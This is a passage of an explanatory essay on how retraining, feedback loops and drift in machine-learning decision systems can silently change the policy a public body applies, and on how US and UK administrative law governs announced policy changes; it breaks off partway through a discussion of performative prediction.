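# How learning systems can change the policy they apply without anyone deciding it, and how to prevent that

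## What does it mean for a learning system to change a policy?

Many public bodies and companies use machine-learning systems to apply a policy to individual cases. A benefits agency might use one to pick out claims for a fraud check, or a bank to screen loan applications. Somebody with authority wrote the policy, and the software uses it to make thousands of decisions a month. The software changes when its operators retrain it on newer data, adjust its settings or install a supplier's new version, and some systems go on learning while in use. Any of these changes can alter who receives a benefit or is investigated, even though the written policy stays the same and no official chose the new pattern of decisions. Administrative law has long required public bodies to announce and justify many changes of policy, but it developed around changes that people make in words.

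### Models, scores and thresholds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines a model as a mathematical construct that produces a prediction from input data. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine which prediction it produces. A training algorithm, not a person, adjusts these numbers until the predictions come close to the known answers in a set of past cases, called the training data. For a benefits agency, the training data might be several years of claims, each labeled with whether an investigator found an error.

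*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three kinds of automation. Some software carries out a rule that people settled beforehand, such as an income limit. Some imitates the informal judgement of human graders or caseworkers. In the third kind, the rule itself comes from patterns in data.

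A model usually outputs a score, such as the probability that a claim contains an error. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the system acts. In the notation of *Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, r(x) is the score for a case with characteristics x, t is the threshold, and the system flags the case if r(x) > t. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a needless review and a missed error are equally bad, t should be 0.5. If a missed error is four times as bad, t should be 0.2, because at that probability of error the expected harm from skipping the review (0.2 × 4) equals the expected harm from reviewing needlessly (0.8 × 1).

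The threshold is a policy judgement expressed as a number, and anyone with access to the system can look it up. The function r is much harder to inspect. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that the source code of a machine-learning system exposes only the learning method, while the decision rule emerges from the data.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system of this kind for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department trained the model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, a summary of findings by the national audit office. DWP's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. Flagged claims go to a caseworker, and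 people make all the payment decisions.

### Retraining, and why organisations do it

Retraining means fitting a model again on new or additional data. It produces new weights and therefore a new r, so the line between flagged and unflagged cases will still move even if no one changes the threshold t. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) studies a case of this. Applicants whom a model has turned down get advice on how to succeed next time, many follow it and reapply, and the decision maker refits the model on the old and new data together. The boundary between acceptance and refusal can then shift although the threshold stays fixed.

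A locked model's parameters do not change after deployment unless someone releases a new version. Without a new release, it gives the same claim the same score in January and in June. With online learning, the parameters keep changing during use, and there is no separate release for anyone to inspect or sign off. FDA noted in an early discussion paper on medical software that, after distribution, such an algorithm may give a different output for the same inputs from the one the agency originally cleared. Many organisations use approaches between these two. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes some that update only when someone notices a problem, some that monitor performance all the time but still release updates one by one, and some that feed new data back into the model continuously.

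Organisations update their models because conditions change and no longer match the training data. In Hatherley's hospital examples, new record-keeping software stores the same facts in a different format, a richer population moves into the neighbourhood and brings different illnesses, or a celebrity's diagnosis prompts many worried people to get tested for a rare condition. A model that used to work well may work badly after any of these events. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, conclude that halting updates altogether is not viable, because a frozen system becomes less suited to its environment as that environment changes. They also count changes other than retraining as relevant, since new thresholds, data pipelines, interfaces and oversight routines can all alter the outputs or how users should interpret them. Here, "update" means any change to a deployed system that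 can alter its outputs.

DWP describes retraining its advances model as part of "the normal course of maintaining and improving the model". It retrains the model after a significant fall in performance, or when a fairness assessment identifies statistical disparities. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (July 2025) found minimal concerns about discrimination but still announced a retraining, on the grounds that a closer match to actual fraud risks could reduce inconsistencies in the disparities it had measured. These are sensible reasons to retrain, but they do not determine which claimants the next version will pick out.

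### The stated policy and the effective decision rule

The stated policy is the rule written in a law, regulation, manual or specification. The effective decision rule is the mapping from cases to outcomes that a system and its operators apply. The definition includes operators because a caseworker who accepts every flag will produce different outcomes from one who checks each flag, even if the system gives both the same scores.

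Stated policies are often too vague to determine exactly what rule is applied, so someone or something has to supply the missing details. In conventional software, the programmer does this. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe programmers who interpret an ambiguous policy using their own judgement and in effect usurp the authority to define it. In a learning system, the training data determine many of these details, and new data can change them even if the stated policy stays the same.

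In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) gives the example of a disability benefits model that relies heavily on applicants' work history but, after retraining, relies on medical evidence instead. The approval rate might barely change, but an applicant who carefully documented their employment would have prepared the wrong evidence. Retraining has changed what Caputo calls "the effective rule being applied" without changing the formal rule.

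Kroll and colleagues use the term procedural regularity for decisions made under an announced set of rules and consistently applied in each case. A system can be consistent between updates and still fail the requirement that its rules be announced, if people know only an earlier version of them. Updates can also lead to unequal treatment. Hatherley imagines two patients, identical in every relevant respect, who get different diagnoses because an update fell between their appointments. Similarly, a benefit claimant could get a different result from a neighbour only because they applied in different months.

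### An example: 10,000 claims a month

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a month, and a regulation requires it to review those "likely to be erroneous". Version 1 of its model sends 2,000 claims to review. The agency then retrains the model on more recent results and sets the threshold so that version 2 also sends 2,000. Before switching over, an analyst runs one month's claims through both versions. Both send the same 1,400 claims to review, but each also sends 600 that the other does not.

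The analyst next separates out the 2,000 claimants with irregular income, people such as seasonal workers whose pay varies from month to month.

| Claimants | Number | Reviews under version 1 | Reviews under version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 2,000 | 500 (25%) | 800 (40%) |
| All others | 8,000 | 1,500 (18.75%) | 1,200 (15%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (20%) |

The regulation and the overall review rate are the same, but 1,200 people, 12% of the total, get a different outcome (engineers call this percentage "churn"). Irregular earners used to be a third more likely than other claimants to face a review, and now they are more than two and a half times as likely. The group totals show only half of the 1,200 changes, as a net increase of 300 reviews among irregular earners and a net decrease of 300 among other claimants. The other 600 changes cancel out within the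 groups.

Irregular income is hard to report correctly, so claims that involve it may contain more errors. If they do, version 2 may be the better reading of "likely to be erroneous". But as Hatherley notes, the latest version's output isn't guaranteed to be more correct. The regulation doesn't determine which version is better, because both fit its wording.

### Three histories behind one number

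Suppose a welfare-rights group learns only that the number of irregular earners under review has risen from 500 to 800 a month. Very different events could have caused the increase.

A manager may have decided that irregular earners under-report their pay, told a programmer to add a fixed amount to their scores, and kept quiet about it. This is an ordinary policy change, though a hidden one. An auditor who finds the instruction learns what was decided and who decided it.

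The policy can also change when an agency retrains the model, as in the example. Nobody gave an instruction about irregular income, and without the analyst's table, nobody might have noticed the change. The agency's files contain a signed and dated decision to retrain the model, but no decision to review more irregular earners.

Alternatively, the model may not have changed. Version 1 and its threshold are still in place, but a downturn has pushed more people into casual work, and 3,200 of the 10,000 claimants now have irregular income. At the old rate of 25%, they produce 800 reviews. The other 6,800 claimants produce 1,275 at their old rate, for a total of 2,075. The agency treats each claim as it would have a year earlier, so the effective decision rule is the same and only the mix of claimants has changed. If the agency now raises the threshold to get back to 2,000 reviews, someone has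 made an update.

A fixed rule can still go wrong as its surroundings change, which is known as drift. Caputo gives the example of an agency that trains a model on disability claims from before the pandemic and then applies it to people with long COVID. The policy itself may also change the population. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models decisions that change the people subject to them, and shows that a policy with the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness before deployment can stop being the best afterwards, even if nobody edits it. In these cases, an official may have to answer for failing to check whether the policy still works as intended.

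In practice these histories overlap. Drift is a standard reason for retraining, so a change in the cases often leads to a change in the rule. It also matters whether anyone knows what the new version will do. If a senior official sees the 40% in the analyst's table and releases version 2 without telling anyone, that official has chosen the new burden on irregular earners, and the case begins to resemble the manager's secret instruction.

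### Who decided?

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament or an agency and a court. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Openness alone does not meet this definition, because information can be public without anyone having to defend it. A policy change is therefore an accountable choice if an identifiable person or body with authority decided to make it, gave reasons for it and can be questioned about it.

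In the retraining case, none of the people involved decided to change the policy. The regulation's drafters wrote "likely to be erroneous" and have not changed the wording since. Caseworkers recorded the results of past reviews, which became training data, but each of them was dealing with one claim at a time. The data scientist chose a dataset and checked the model's accuracy. The head of operations approved the retraining, perhaps for excellent reasons. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) sets out a way to arrive at such reasons. The organisation puts a number on the downside of changing the model and on the downside of keeping one that has become biased, uses the two to work out how much evidence of a real shift it needs, and retrains when the evidence exceeds that threshold. An official who followed this method could tell a parliamentary committee precisely why the agency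 retrained in March, but could not say why irregular earners should now face a 40% chance of review, except that the model came out that way. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe this as a general effect of software, which disperses responsibility until a decision seems to come from no one.

An agency that chooses to use a learning system accepts in advance whatever the system will learn. Kroll and colleagues observe that fielding a system whose results are hard to predict is itself a design decision. The agency's leaders should therefore answer for the result and can't blame the software. But an accountable choice also requires a reason for the particular result. Agreeing to the procedure doesn't provide one, so anyone who later asks the agency for its reason will get one made up after the fact.

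For version 2 to be an accountable choice, someone with authority over review policy would have had to see the increase from 25% to 40% before release, judge that the evidence of errors among irregular earners justified it, and record those reasons under their own name. That person might well have approved the increase.

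## Why does administrative law require policy changes to be announced?

Suppose the benefits agency had raised the review rate for irregular earners from 25% to 40% by rewriting its regulation instead of retraining its model. In the United States, a federal agency that changes its rules is subject to the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which governs how agencies make rules and decide individual cases, and how courts review both. Congress often lets unelected officials make rules that bind the public as a statute would. The Act sets conditions on that power, and they generally apply to changing a rule as well as making one.

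### What counts as a rule

Section 551 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future ..." that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, or describes the agency's organisation and procedures. Rule making means "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule", so it includes changes to existing rules. Almost everything else an agency decides is adjudication, which ends in an order about a particular party.

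*U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, divides the definition of a rule into three parts. The agency must have made a statement, the statement must concern the future, and it must affect law or policy or describe the agency's procedures. A change in how an agency will use its discretion meets the third requirement. A line in a staff manual telling caseworkers to review irregular earners more often would therefore be a rule. It is much less clear whether a new set of model weights is a "statement."

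### From proposal to final rule

Section 553 sets out the notice-and-comment procedure. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. According to the National Archives text, the notice must cite the legal authority for the proposal and give either the proposal's substance or "a description of the subjects and issues involved". Anyone interested can then send written data, views or arguments, which the agency has to consider. The agency publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

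In the benefits example, a seasonal workers' association might write in to explain that one confusing question on the claim form causes most of the errors. The agency might then fix the form and drop the extra reviews. Members of the public can also start the process by petitioning for a rule change. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* notes that an agency that refuses a petition must give prompt notice and briefly state its grounds.

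Comments sometimes persuade an agency to adopt a rule that differs from its proposal. Courts let it do so without a new round of comments if the final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that interested people should have seen the change coming and commented on it. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007). The Labor Department had proposed to extend minimum-wage and overtime protection to some home-care workers employed by outside companies, then decided against it. The Court thought this was reasonably foreseeable, because an agency is still considering a proposal and might withdraw it. By the same reasoning, an agency that proposed to review 40% of irregular earners could probably decide to review 35% of them, or to change nothing. It could not adopt a rule about claimants with disabled children, because they had no reason to read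 the notice.

### The duty to publish

Section 552, known as the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), separately requires agencies to publish their general rules, policy statements and interpretations in the Federal Register, along with each amendment or repeal. Agencies must also make some other material available for inspection, including final opinions in individual cases and staff manuals that affect the public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The "Automatic" Disclosure Provisions of FOIA* (1992) describes the inspection duty as a way of exposing an agency's "secret law", and advises agencies to update what they publish in the Federal Register at least every quarter.

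If an agency fails to publish material it was required to publish, it can't use that material to the disadvantage of anyone who didn't actually know about it in time. The U.S. Department of Justice cites *Anderson v. Butz*, a 1977 case in which a federal appeals court ordered food stamp refunds because the agency had not complied with the publication requirement. Agencies can still withhold material that falls under one of FOIA's exemptions.

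### What a court can check

People harmed by a rule can often challenge it in court. Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or that was taken without following a required procedure (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Judges decide this by reviewing the administrative record, which is broadly the material the agency had before it when it acted.

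This standard is fairly forgiving, since judges don't ask whether they would have made the same choice. But in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required an agency to examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. The agency had repealed a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Court reviewed the repeal as strictly as it would have reviewed a new rule.

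An agency also has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave when it acted. *A Change of Policy* (Phillips, 2021) recounts that in 1943 the Supreme Court sent a case back to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) because the commission had not sufficiently explained its decision. In 2020 the Court applied the same rule to the government's decision to end a programme protecting people who had come to the country illegally as children. It refused to consider new reasons from a memorandum that a later official wrote nine months after the decision. If an agency head approved a retraining because it improved accuracy, and only later came up with a reason for reviewing 40% of irregular earners, a court would refuse to consider that reason too.

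### Binding rules, interpretations and policy statements

Agencies must use notice and comment only for some rules. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court distinguished legislative rules, which go through the procedure and have the "force and effect of law", from interpretive rules, which tell people how an agency reads a statute or regulation that already binds them. Section 553 exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy from notice and comment. In a general statement of policy, an agency describes how it plans to use its discretion. For example, a regulation requiring review of claims "likely to be erroneous" would be a legislative rule. A bulletin explaining that "income" in that regulation includes tips would be an interpretive rule, and an announcement that the agency will concentrate on seasonal workers this year would be a policy statement.

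Agencies and courts often disagree about whether an agency has interpreted an existing rule or made a new one. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required sturdy enclosures for animals, and an internal memorandum required a perimeter fence eight feet high for dangerous ones. A federal appeals court held that the department should have used notice and comment for the fence rule. Nobody could derive the number eight by interpreting the regulation, so somebody must have chosen it. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.2 on a risk score looks like a similar choice.

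*Mortgage Bankers* was about whether mortgage-loan officers were exempt from overtime law. According to Midpage's case summary, *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn*, the Labor Department concluded in letters of 1999 and 2001 that they were not, decided in 2006 that they were, and withdrew that view in 2010. It didn't ask for comments before either reversal. The federal appeals court in Washington had a doctrine requiring notice and comment before an agency significantly revised an interpretive rule. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the doctrine because, according to SCOTUSblog's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, it required more than the maximum procedure in the Act. An agency can issue an interpretation without asking for comments, so it can also change one that way.

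Employers therefore faced two reversals in about a decade without a formal chance to comment on either. The Court noted that judges can still review a change for arbitrariness, and that overtime law protects some employers who relied in good faith on the department's earlier written view.

### When an agency changes its mind

The leading case on how courts review an agency's reversal for arbitrariness is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For years the Federal Communications Commission had not treated a single stray swear word on live television as indecent. It abandoned that position in 2004 and then applied its new policy to two awards shows that Fox had already broadcast. Fox argued that the commission had not justified the reversal.

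The Supreme Court ruled for the commission, five votes to four. It held that a new policy must be lawful, and that the agency must have good reasons for it and believe it is better than the old one. A "conscious change of course" adequately indicates that belief, and the agency doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better. The agency must also show that it knows it is changing position, and it cannot depart from a policy silently or disregard rules still in force. It must explain the new policy in more detail if that policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. The dissenters thought an agency should also have to explain why it had changed its policy, as well as why the new one was reasonable.

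The commission had given adequate reasons for changing its policy, but Fox still won in the end. In 2012 the Court set aside the findings against the broadcaster because the commission had not given it fair notice of the new policy before the shows aired.

In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a Labor Department rule because the department had barely explained its change of policy. From 1978 the department accepted that car dealerships did not owe overtime to service advisors, the employees who sell repairs to customers. In 2008 it proposed to write this into its regulations, but in 2011 it adopted the opposite view. Dealerships had negotiated pay for decades on the old understanding, so the Court held that the department owed them a real explanation.

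The latest case in the line, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), was largely about whether the agency had changed its position at all. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids said that FDA had rejected their products using criteria that did not match its earlier guidance. An appeals court agreed and called this a "surprise switcheroo". The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that ruling. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the justices thought the lower court was too eager to find commitments in ambiguous guidance full of caveats. On most points, they thought the refusals were consistent enough with what FDA had told applicants. FDA had also called marketing plans important and then not read them. The Court sent that issue back to the appeals court to decide whether the error was harmless.

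The Court also ruled that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion does not count as reliance, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) reports. This doctrine would probably give little help to a claimant who had only expected not to be picked for a fraud check. Caputo's disability applicant, who documented years of employment because the old model used that history, has a better argument.

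These cases give agencies a lot of freedom, but they assume that somebody at the agency knows the policy has changed. They also require a definite old position to compare with the new one. If the stated policy is as vague as "likely to be erroneous", an agency can say it has applied the same policy all along.

### Five functions

GAO, quoting a court, says notice and comment gives people "fair warning of potential changes in the law" and a chance to be heard, and gives the agency a chance to avoid errors. The procedures described so far serve five functions.

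| Function | What it provides | Main legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Time to learn of a change and adjust before it applies | Notice, the 30-day delay and the duty to publish |
| Reasons | An explanation of the change that others can test | The statement of basis and purpose, and the *Fox* cases |
| Participation | A chance to offer facts and objections while the agency can still change its mind | The comment period and the right to petition |
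| Attribution | An identifiable official or body that answers for the change | Publication of the decision in the agency's name |
| Record | The evidence a court needs to check the reasons | Review under section 706 |

Attribution has no section of its own in the Act, but it follows from the form in which agencies make rules, because someone with authority has to sign a document. Reasons, attribution and a record are mostly what make a change an accountable choice, while warning and participation mainly protect the people it affects. An agency can provide some of the five without the others. When the health department changed its policy on public comments in 2025, its one-page notice gave reasons and had the Secretary's signature, but the change took effect on the day of publication and nobody outside the department had a chance to comment.

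### Where the duties stop

The procedures have large gaps, and some of them are in the areas where agencies are likely to use learning systems.

An agency can make policy without issuing a rule. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) (*Chenery II*), the company argued that the SEC could not reject its reorganisation plan when no general rule prohibited the terms. The Supreme Court disagreed. As Phillips recounts, it thought that some principles "must await their own development" and left the choice between a general rule and case-by-case decisions mainly to the agency. The agency may even apply a new principle to past conduct, if that would do less harm than a result that goes against the statute. When an agency makes policy this way, people may learn of it only when the agency applies it to someone. The company in *Chenery II* did get a hearing and an order with reasons, which other companies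 could read, but a claimant whom a model selects for review may get neither.

Section 553 also exempts rules of "agency organization, procedure, or practice" from notice and comment. GAO explains that agencies need latitude to run their internal operations. When the tax authority moved a check on health insurance from after a return was filed to the moment of filing, GAO treated the change as procedural because taxpayers' obligations and the standard for judging them stayed the same. GAO contrasts this with a case in which the Interstate Commerce Commission stopped telling trucking companies that a competitor had applied for emergency authority to serve an area, which a court found had a substantial effect on outsiders.

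An agency's choice of whom to check can count as procedural. In *American Hospital Association v. Bowen* (1987), a federal appeals court considered instructions to reviewers about which Medicare hospital admissions to focus on. The court treated most of the instructions as an enforcement plan that needed no public comment, because the standard for paying hospitals stayed the same. An agency could make a similar argument for reviewing irregular earners more often.

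For a benefits agency, though, the most important exemption is section 553(a)(2), which covers matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". It removes all the duties in section 553, including the 30-day delay and the right to petition. If the agency in the example were federal and no other statute applied, it could rewrite its regulation without consulting the public. It would still have to publish the change, and a court could still review the change for arbitrariness.

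For half a century, several departments chose not to use this exemption. In 1970, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the predecessor of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted the Richardson Waiver, a policy that committed it to notice and comment for grants and benefits. According to GAO, the department reasoned that the public benefit of wider participation should outweigh the inconvenience and delay.

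HHS's *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) ended the waiver on March 3, 2025. The department wrote that the waiver imposed costs and made it harder to adapt quickly. It also called the waiver contrary to the Act, citing *Mortgage Bankers*, which held that courts may not demand more than the Act's maximum procedure. This argument is weak because *Mortgage Bankers* limited what courts can impose on agencies, and the Supreme Court had accepted in an earlier case that agencies may choose to offer more procedure. HHS agencies can still take comments voluntarily, and must do so where another statute requires it, as Medicare law often does.

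GAO concluded in August 2025 that the withdrawal was itself a rule that HHS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. HHS had called it a procedural matter, but GAO found that it substantially affected outsiders, who lost a right to notice and comment that courts had enforced. Courts have not fully tested the withdrawal. In May 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a case that touched on it because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Tompkins, Freund and colleagues (2026), in *SBA Publishes Final Rule Eliminating Long-Standing Notice and Comment Procedures*, report that the judge also rejected an argument based on the department's long practice of taking comments, reasoning that exceeding a statute's requirements doesn't change them.

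Other agencies have done the same. The Department of Agriculture gave up its waiver in 2013, after taking public comments for 30 days, and the Labor Department followed in 2025. The Small Business Administration (SBA) ended its 1974 commitment on August 31, 2026, with a final rule entitled "Rescinding Unnecessary Notice and Comment Procedures". The SBA issued the rule without notice and comment, made it effective the same day, and described the change as nonsubstantive. GAO had rejected much the same description of the HHS withdrawal a year earlier, though under a different statute.

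### Do these procedures make government too slow?

The agencies that withdrew their waivers all complained of delay. The SBA wanted to act "more nimbly", and the Labor Department used the word "ossification", legal scholars' term for rulemaking so burdened with procedure that agencies avoid it. Phillips, a former government lawyer, argues that the burden is real. Agencies have to answer every issue that someone might later raise in court, without knowing which ones will matter, and companies can flood the record with self-serving material. Analysis and White House approval add months or years. Slow procedure also keeps bad rules in force while the people who would gain from a correction wait.

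Courts, presidents and later Congresses added most of the burden Phillips complains about, however. Section 553 of the Act itself requires a notice, a chance to comment and a concise explanation. It also lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The savings from skipping it can be small. Tompkins and colleagues report that the SBA expects to save $32,340 a year.

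Dropping the procedure can also shift costs to other people. Schwabe's *SBA Removes a Rulemaking Safeguard*, a law firm's analysis, describes a company that commits money to a contract or partnership and then finds that a new rule has changed one of its assumptions. The company could have pointed out the problem in a comment before the rule was issued. Once the rule is in place, it may have to sue, which small firms can least afford.

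The objection that rulemaking is slow applies most strongly to public participation. An agency can publish, explain and sign a change in days, but it needs weeks or months to collect comments and answer them properly. Phillips proposes that agencies instead make more policy through individual cases, while publishing notices, inviting outside briefs and telling the public about each new policy. He would thus keep the reasons and the publicity, but look for a quicker way to get participation.

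### An unpublished policy in Britain

The United Kingdom has no general statute that requires government departments to take comments before they change a policy. A duty to consult usually comes from a particular statute, a promise or an established practice. But British courts have developed strong rules about publishing policies and following them. In the leading case, *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the rule the department applied no longer matched its stated policy.

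When foreign nationals finish a prison sentence, the Home Office decides whether to detain them while it arranges their deportation. Its published policy had a presumption in favour of release. In April 2006, after a scandal over prisoners it had released without considering deportation, it began to detain almost everyone in this position. It did not publish this policy until September 2008. Senior officials concealed the practice, which they knew was open to legal challenge.

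Two of the men the Home Office detained, Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty, sued for false imprisonment. The Supreme Court held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by applying a near-blanket detention policy that contradicted its published one. Lord Dyson, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that people need to know the policy in force so that they can make informed representations before officials decide their case. A department may change its policy, but until it does so openly, it must follow the published version unless it has good reason not to.

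The government replied that both men had committed serious crimes and that it would have detained them under the published policy anyway. Six of the nine justices held that the detention was still unlawful because the Home Office had used the wrong policy to decide on it. The Court awarded each man only £1 in compensation because the published policy would probably have led to the same result.

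## How can a decision rule change when nobody decides to change it?

In *Lumba*, senior officials had chosen the unpublished policy. A learning system's effective decision rule can change without such a choice in at least six ways. In each, people decide something, such as when to retrain or how to word a form, but nobody decides what should happen to the claimants whose results change.

| Source of the change | What people decide | What nobody decides | Evidence |
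|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a schedule | How often to retrain, and on which data | How much each factor will count | Routine practice in public bodies |
| Learning from the system's own results | To treat past findings as a measure of risk | That past attention should attract more attention | Proofs and simulations |
| Predictions that alter outcomes | To minimise prediction error | Where repeated retraining will end up | Proofs and simulations |
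| Learning in use | What to reward and what to store | Which behaviour will earn the reward | Commercial products and laboratory experiments |
| Changes to incoming data | How to define a field or scale a score | What the new values will do to later decisions | A recognised cause of drift, with little measurement of who is affected |
| A locked model in a changing population | To leave the model alone | How many people it will flag | Alert counts from hospitals |

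### Retraining on a schedule

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System for pupils in grades 6 to 9. The system used more than 40 characteristics of each pupil to estimate their chance of graduating on time, and classified them as low, moderate or high risk. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department fitted the model to a past cohort of students and updated it every year. A pupil's risk category therefore depended partly on how students in an earlier cohort had fared.

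Refitting a model on new data can change the rule it applies. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model that scores each claim by the error rate among similar claims in last year's data. The model looks at only two characteristics, a recent change of address and irregular income, and nobody has both. In the first year, 25% of claims from people who had just moved contained errors, against 15% of claims from irregular earners. With a threshold of 0.2, the agency reviews the movers and not the irregular earners. It then starts checking addresses automatically, and errors among movers fall to 10%, while errors among irregular earners rise to 22% over the same year. After the next scheduled refit, the agency reviews the irregular earners and not the movers. Someone may have set the annual schedule long before irregular earners became the riskier group.

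Different retraining methods can also produce different models from the same records. *How do I update my model?* (Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of updating models that predict how a business process, such as a loan application, will end. An organisation can refit the model on old and new data together, with or without retuning its hyperparameters, the settings that control how flexibly it fits the data. It can also adjust the existing model step by step with the new cases. The best predictions came from step-by-step updating, which was almost immediate, and from full retraining with retuning, which could take hours or even days. An engineer might reasonably choose between these two on speed, but the choice can also affect who gets flagged.

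### Learning from the system's own results

Suppose an agency inspects 100 claims a month across two districts, North and South, where 10% of claims contain errors. For historical reasons, North gets 60 inspections and South gets 40, so inspectors find 6 errors in North and 4 in South. If the agency trains a model on the number of errors found, the model attributes 60% of the risk to North, and next month's inspections again split 60 to 40. Each month's data then seem to confirm that North is riskier.

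A manager might now decide to concentrate on the "worse" district. All 100 inspections go to North, where inspectors find 10 errors, and nobody finds any in South. A model that learns from these results will rate South as free of errors.

Dividing findings by inspections would have exposed the mistake at the start, since 6/60 and 4/40 are both 10%. Once South gets no inspections, this check no longer works there. It's also easy to leave out the division, for example by recording every claim that nobody inspected as error-free.

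*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves what happens if such a loop runs indefinitely. Its model has one police officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes previously recorded in each district. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer visits the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, someone adds another ball of that colour.

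When the two districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is a random number from a beta distribution, not necessarily an even split. The distribution's shape here depends only on the numbers of balls at the start. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the share will settle between 50% and 70% in about 19 runs out of 20. More data can't correct the initial imbalance, because the officer collects it in proportion to that imbalance.

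If the rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every visit. In Ensign and colleagues' example, the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, and the officer ends up in B with probability 1. Starting from an even split, the next new ball is red with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.11), or 47.6%. That is below the current 50%, so the red share tends to fall, as it does from every later split.

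This can take a long time, though. If the model followed its average behaviour, an urn starting with 50 balls of each colour would need about 150,000 recorded crimes before the red share fell to a third. The proof is therefore a poor guide to what a real police force would see within a few years if its districts were this similar. Larger differences in crime rates and discarding old records both speed up the process.

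Ensign and colleagues' simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California, had both. It used data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had compiled. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first district. When the records contained only crimes that officers had discovered themselves, the simulation converged on sending all patrols there. Including residents' reports with equal weight reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

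They correct for this by discarding findings in proportion to how often officers visit each district. If officers spend 90% of their days in one district, the department drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the benefits example, the agency would keep 40% of North's 6 findings and 60% of South's 4, an average of 2.4 from each. The model would then estimate equal risk in both.

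They also tested the correction on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, which they retrained every day on the previous 180 days of records. Without the correction, the program's predictions fluctuated wildly between runs and did not converge to the right ratio. With it, the predictions were still noisy but centred on roughly the right ratio.

This evidence comes from simulated patrols. The correction assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is, and it requires some visits to every district. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that agencies set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide, which could supply the missing data.

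### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, crime rates stay the same and only the records change. A prediction can also change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower higher interest because its model predicts a high risk of default. The higher interest makes the loan harder to repay, so the prediction makes default more likely.

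Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes models that predict which patients will return to hospital, so that staff can help those patients avoid it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) warns that naive retraining then inherits a bias that the previous model put into the data. Suppose nurses phone every frail patient the model flags, and most of them stay well. The next version may learn that frail patients are low-risk and stop flagging them, which would end the calls that kept them well.

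Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model. Repeated retraining fits each new model to data that the current one has helped to produce:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θₜ)

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

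Whether retraining gets there depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity (ε) limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change. Moving the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance.
- Strong convexity (γ) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best-fitting model. If γ is high, the data pin the model down firmly.
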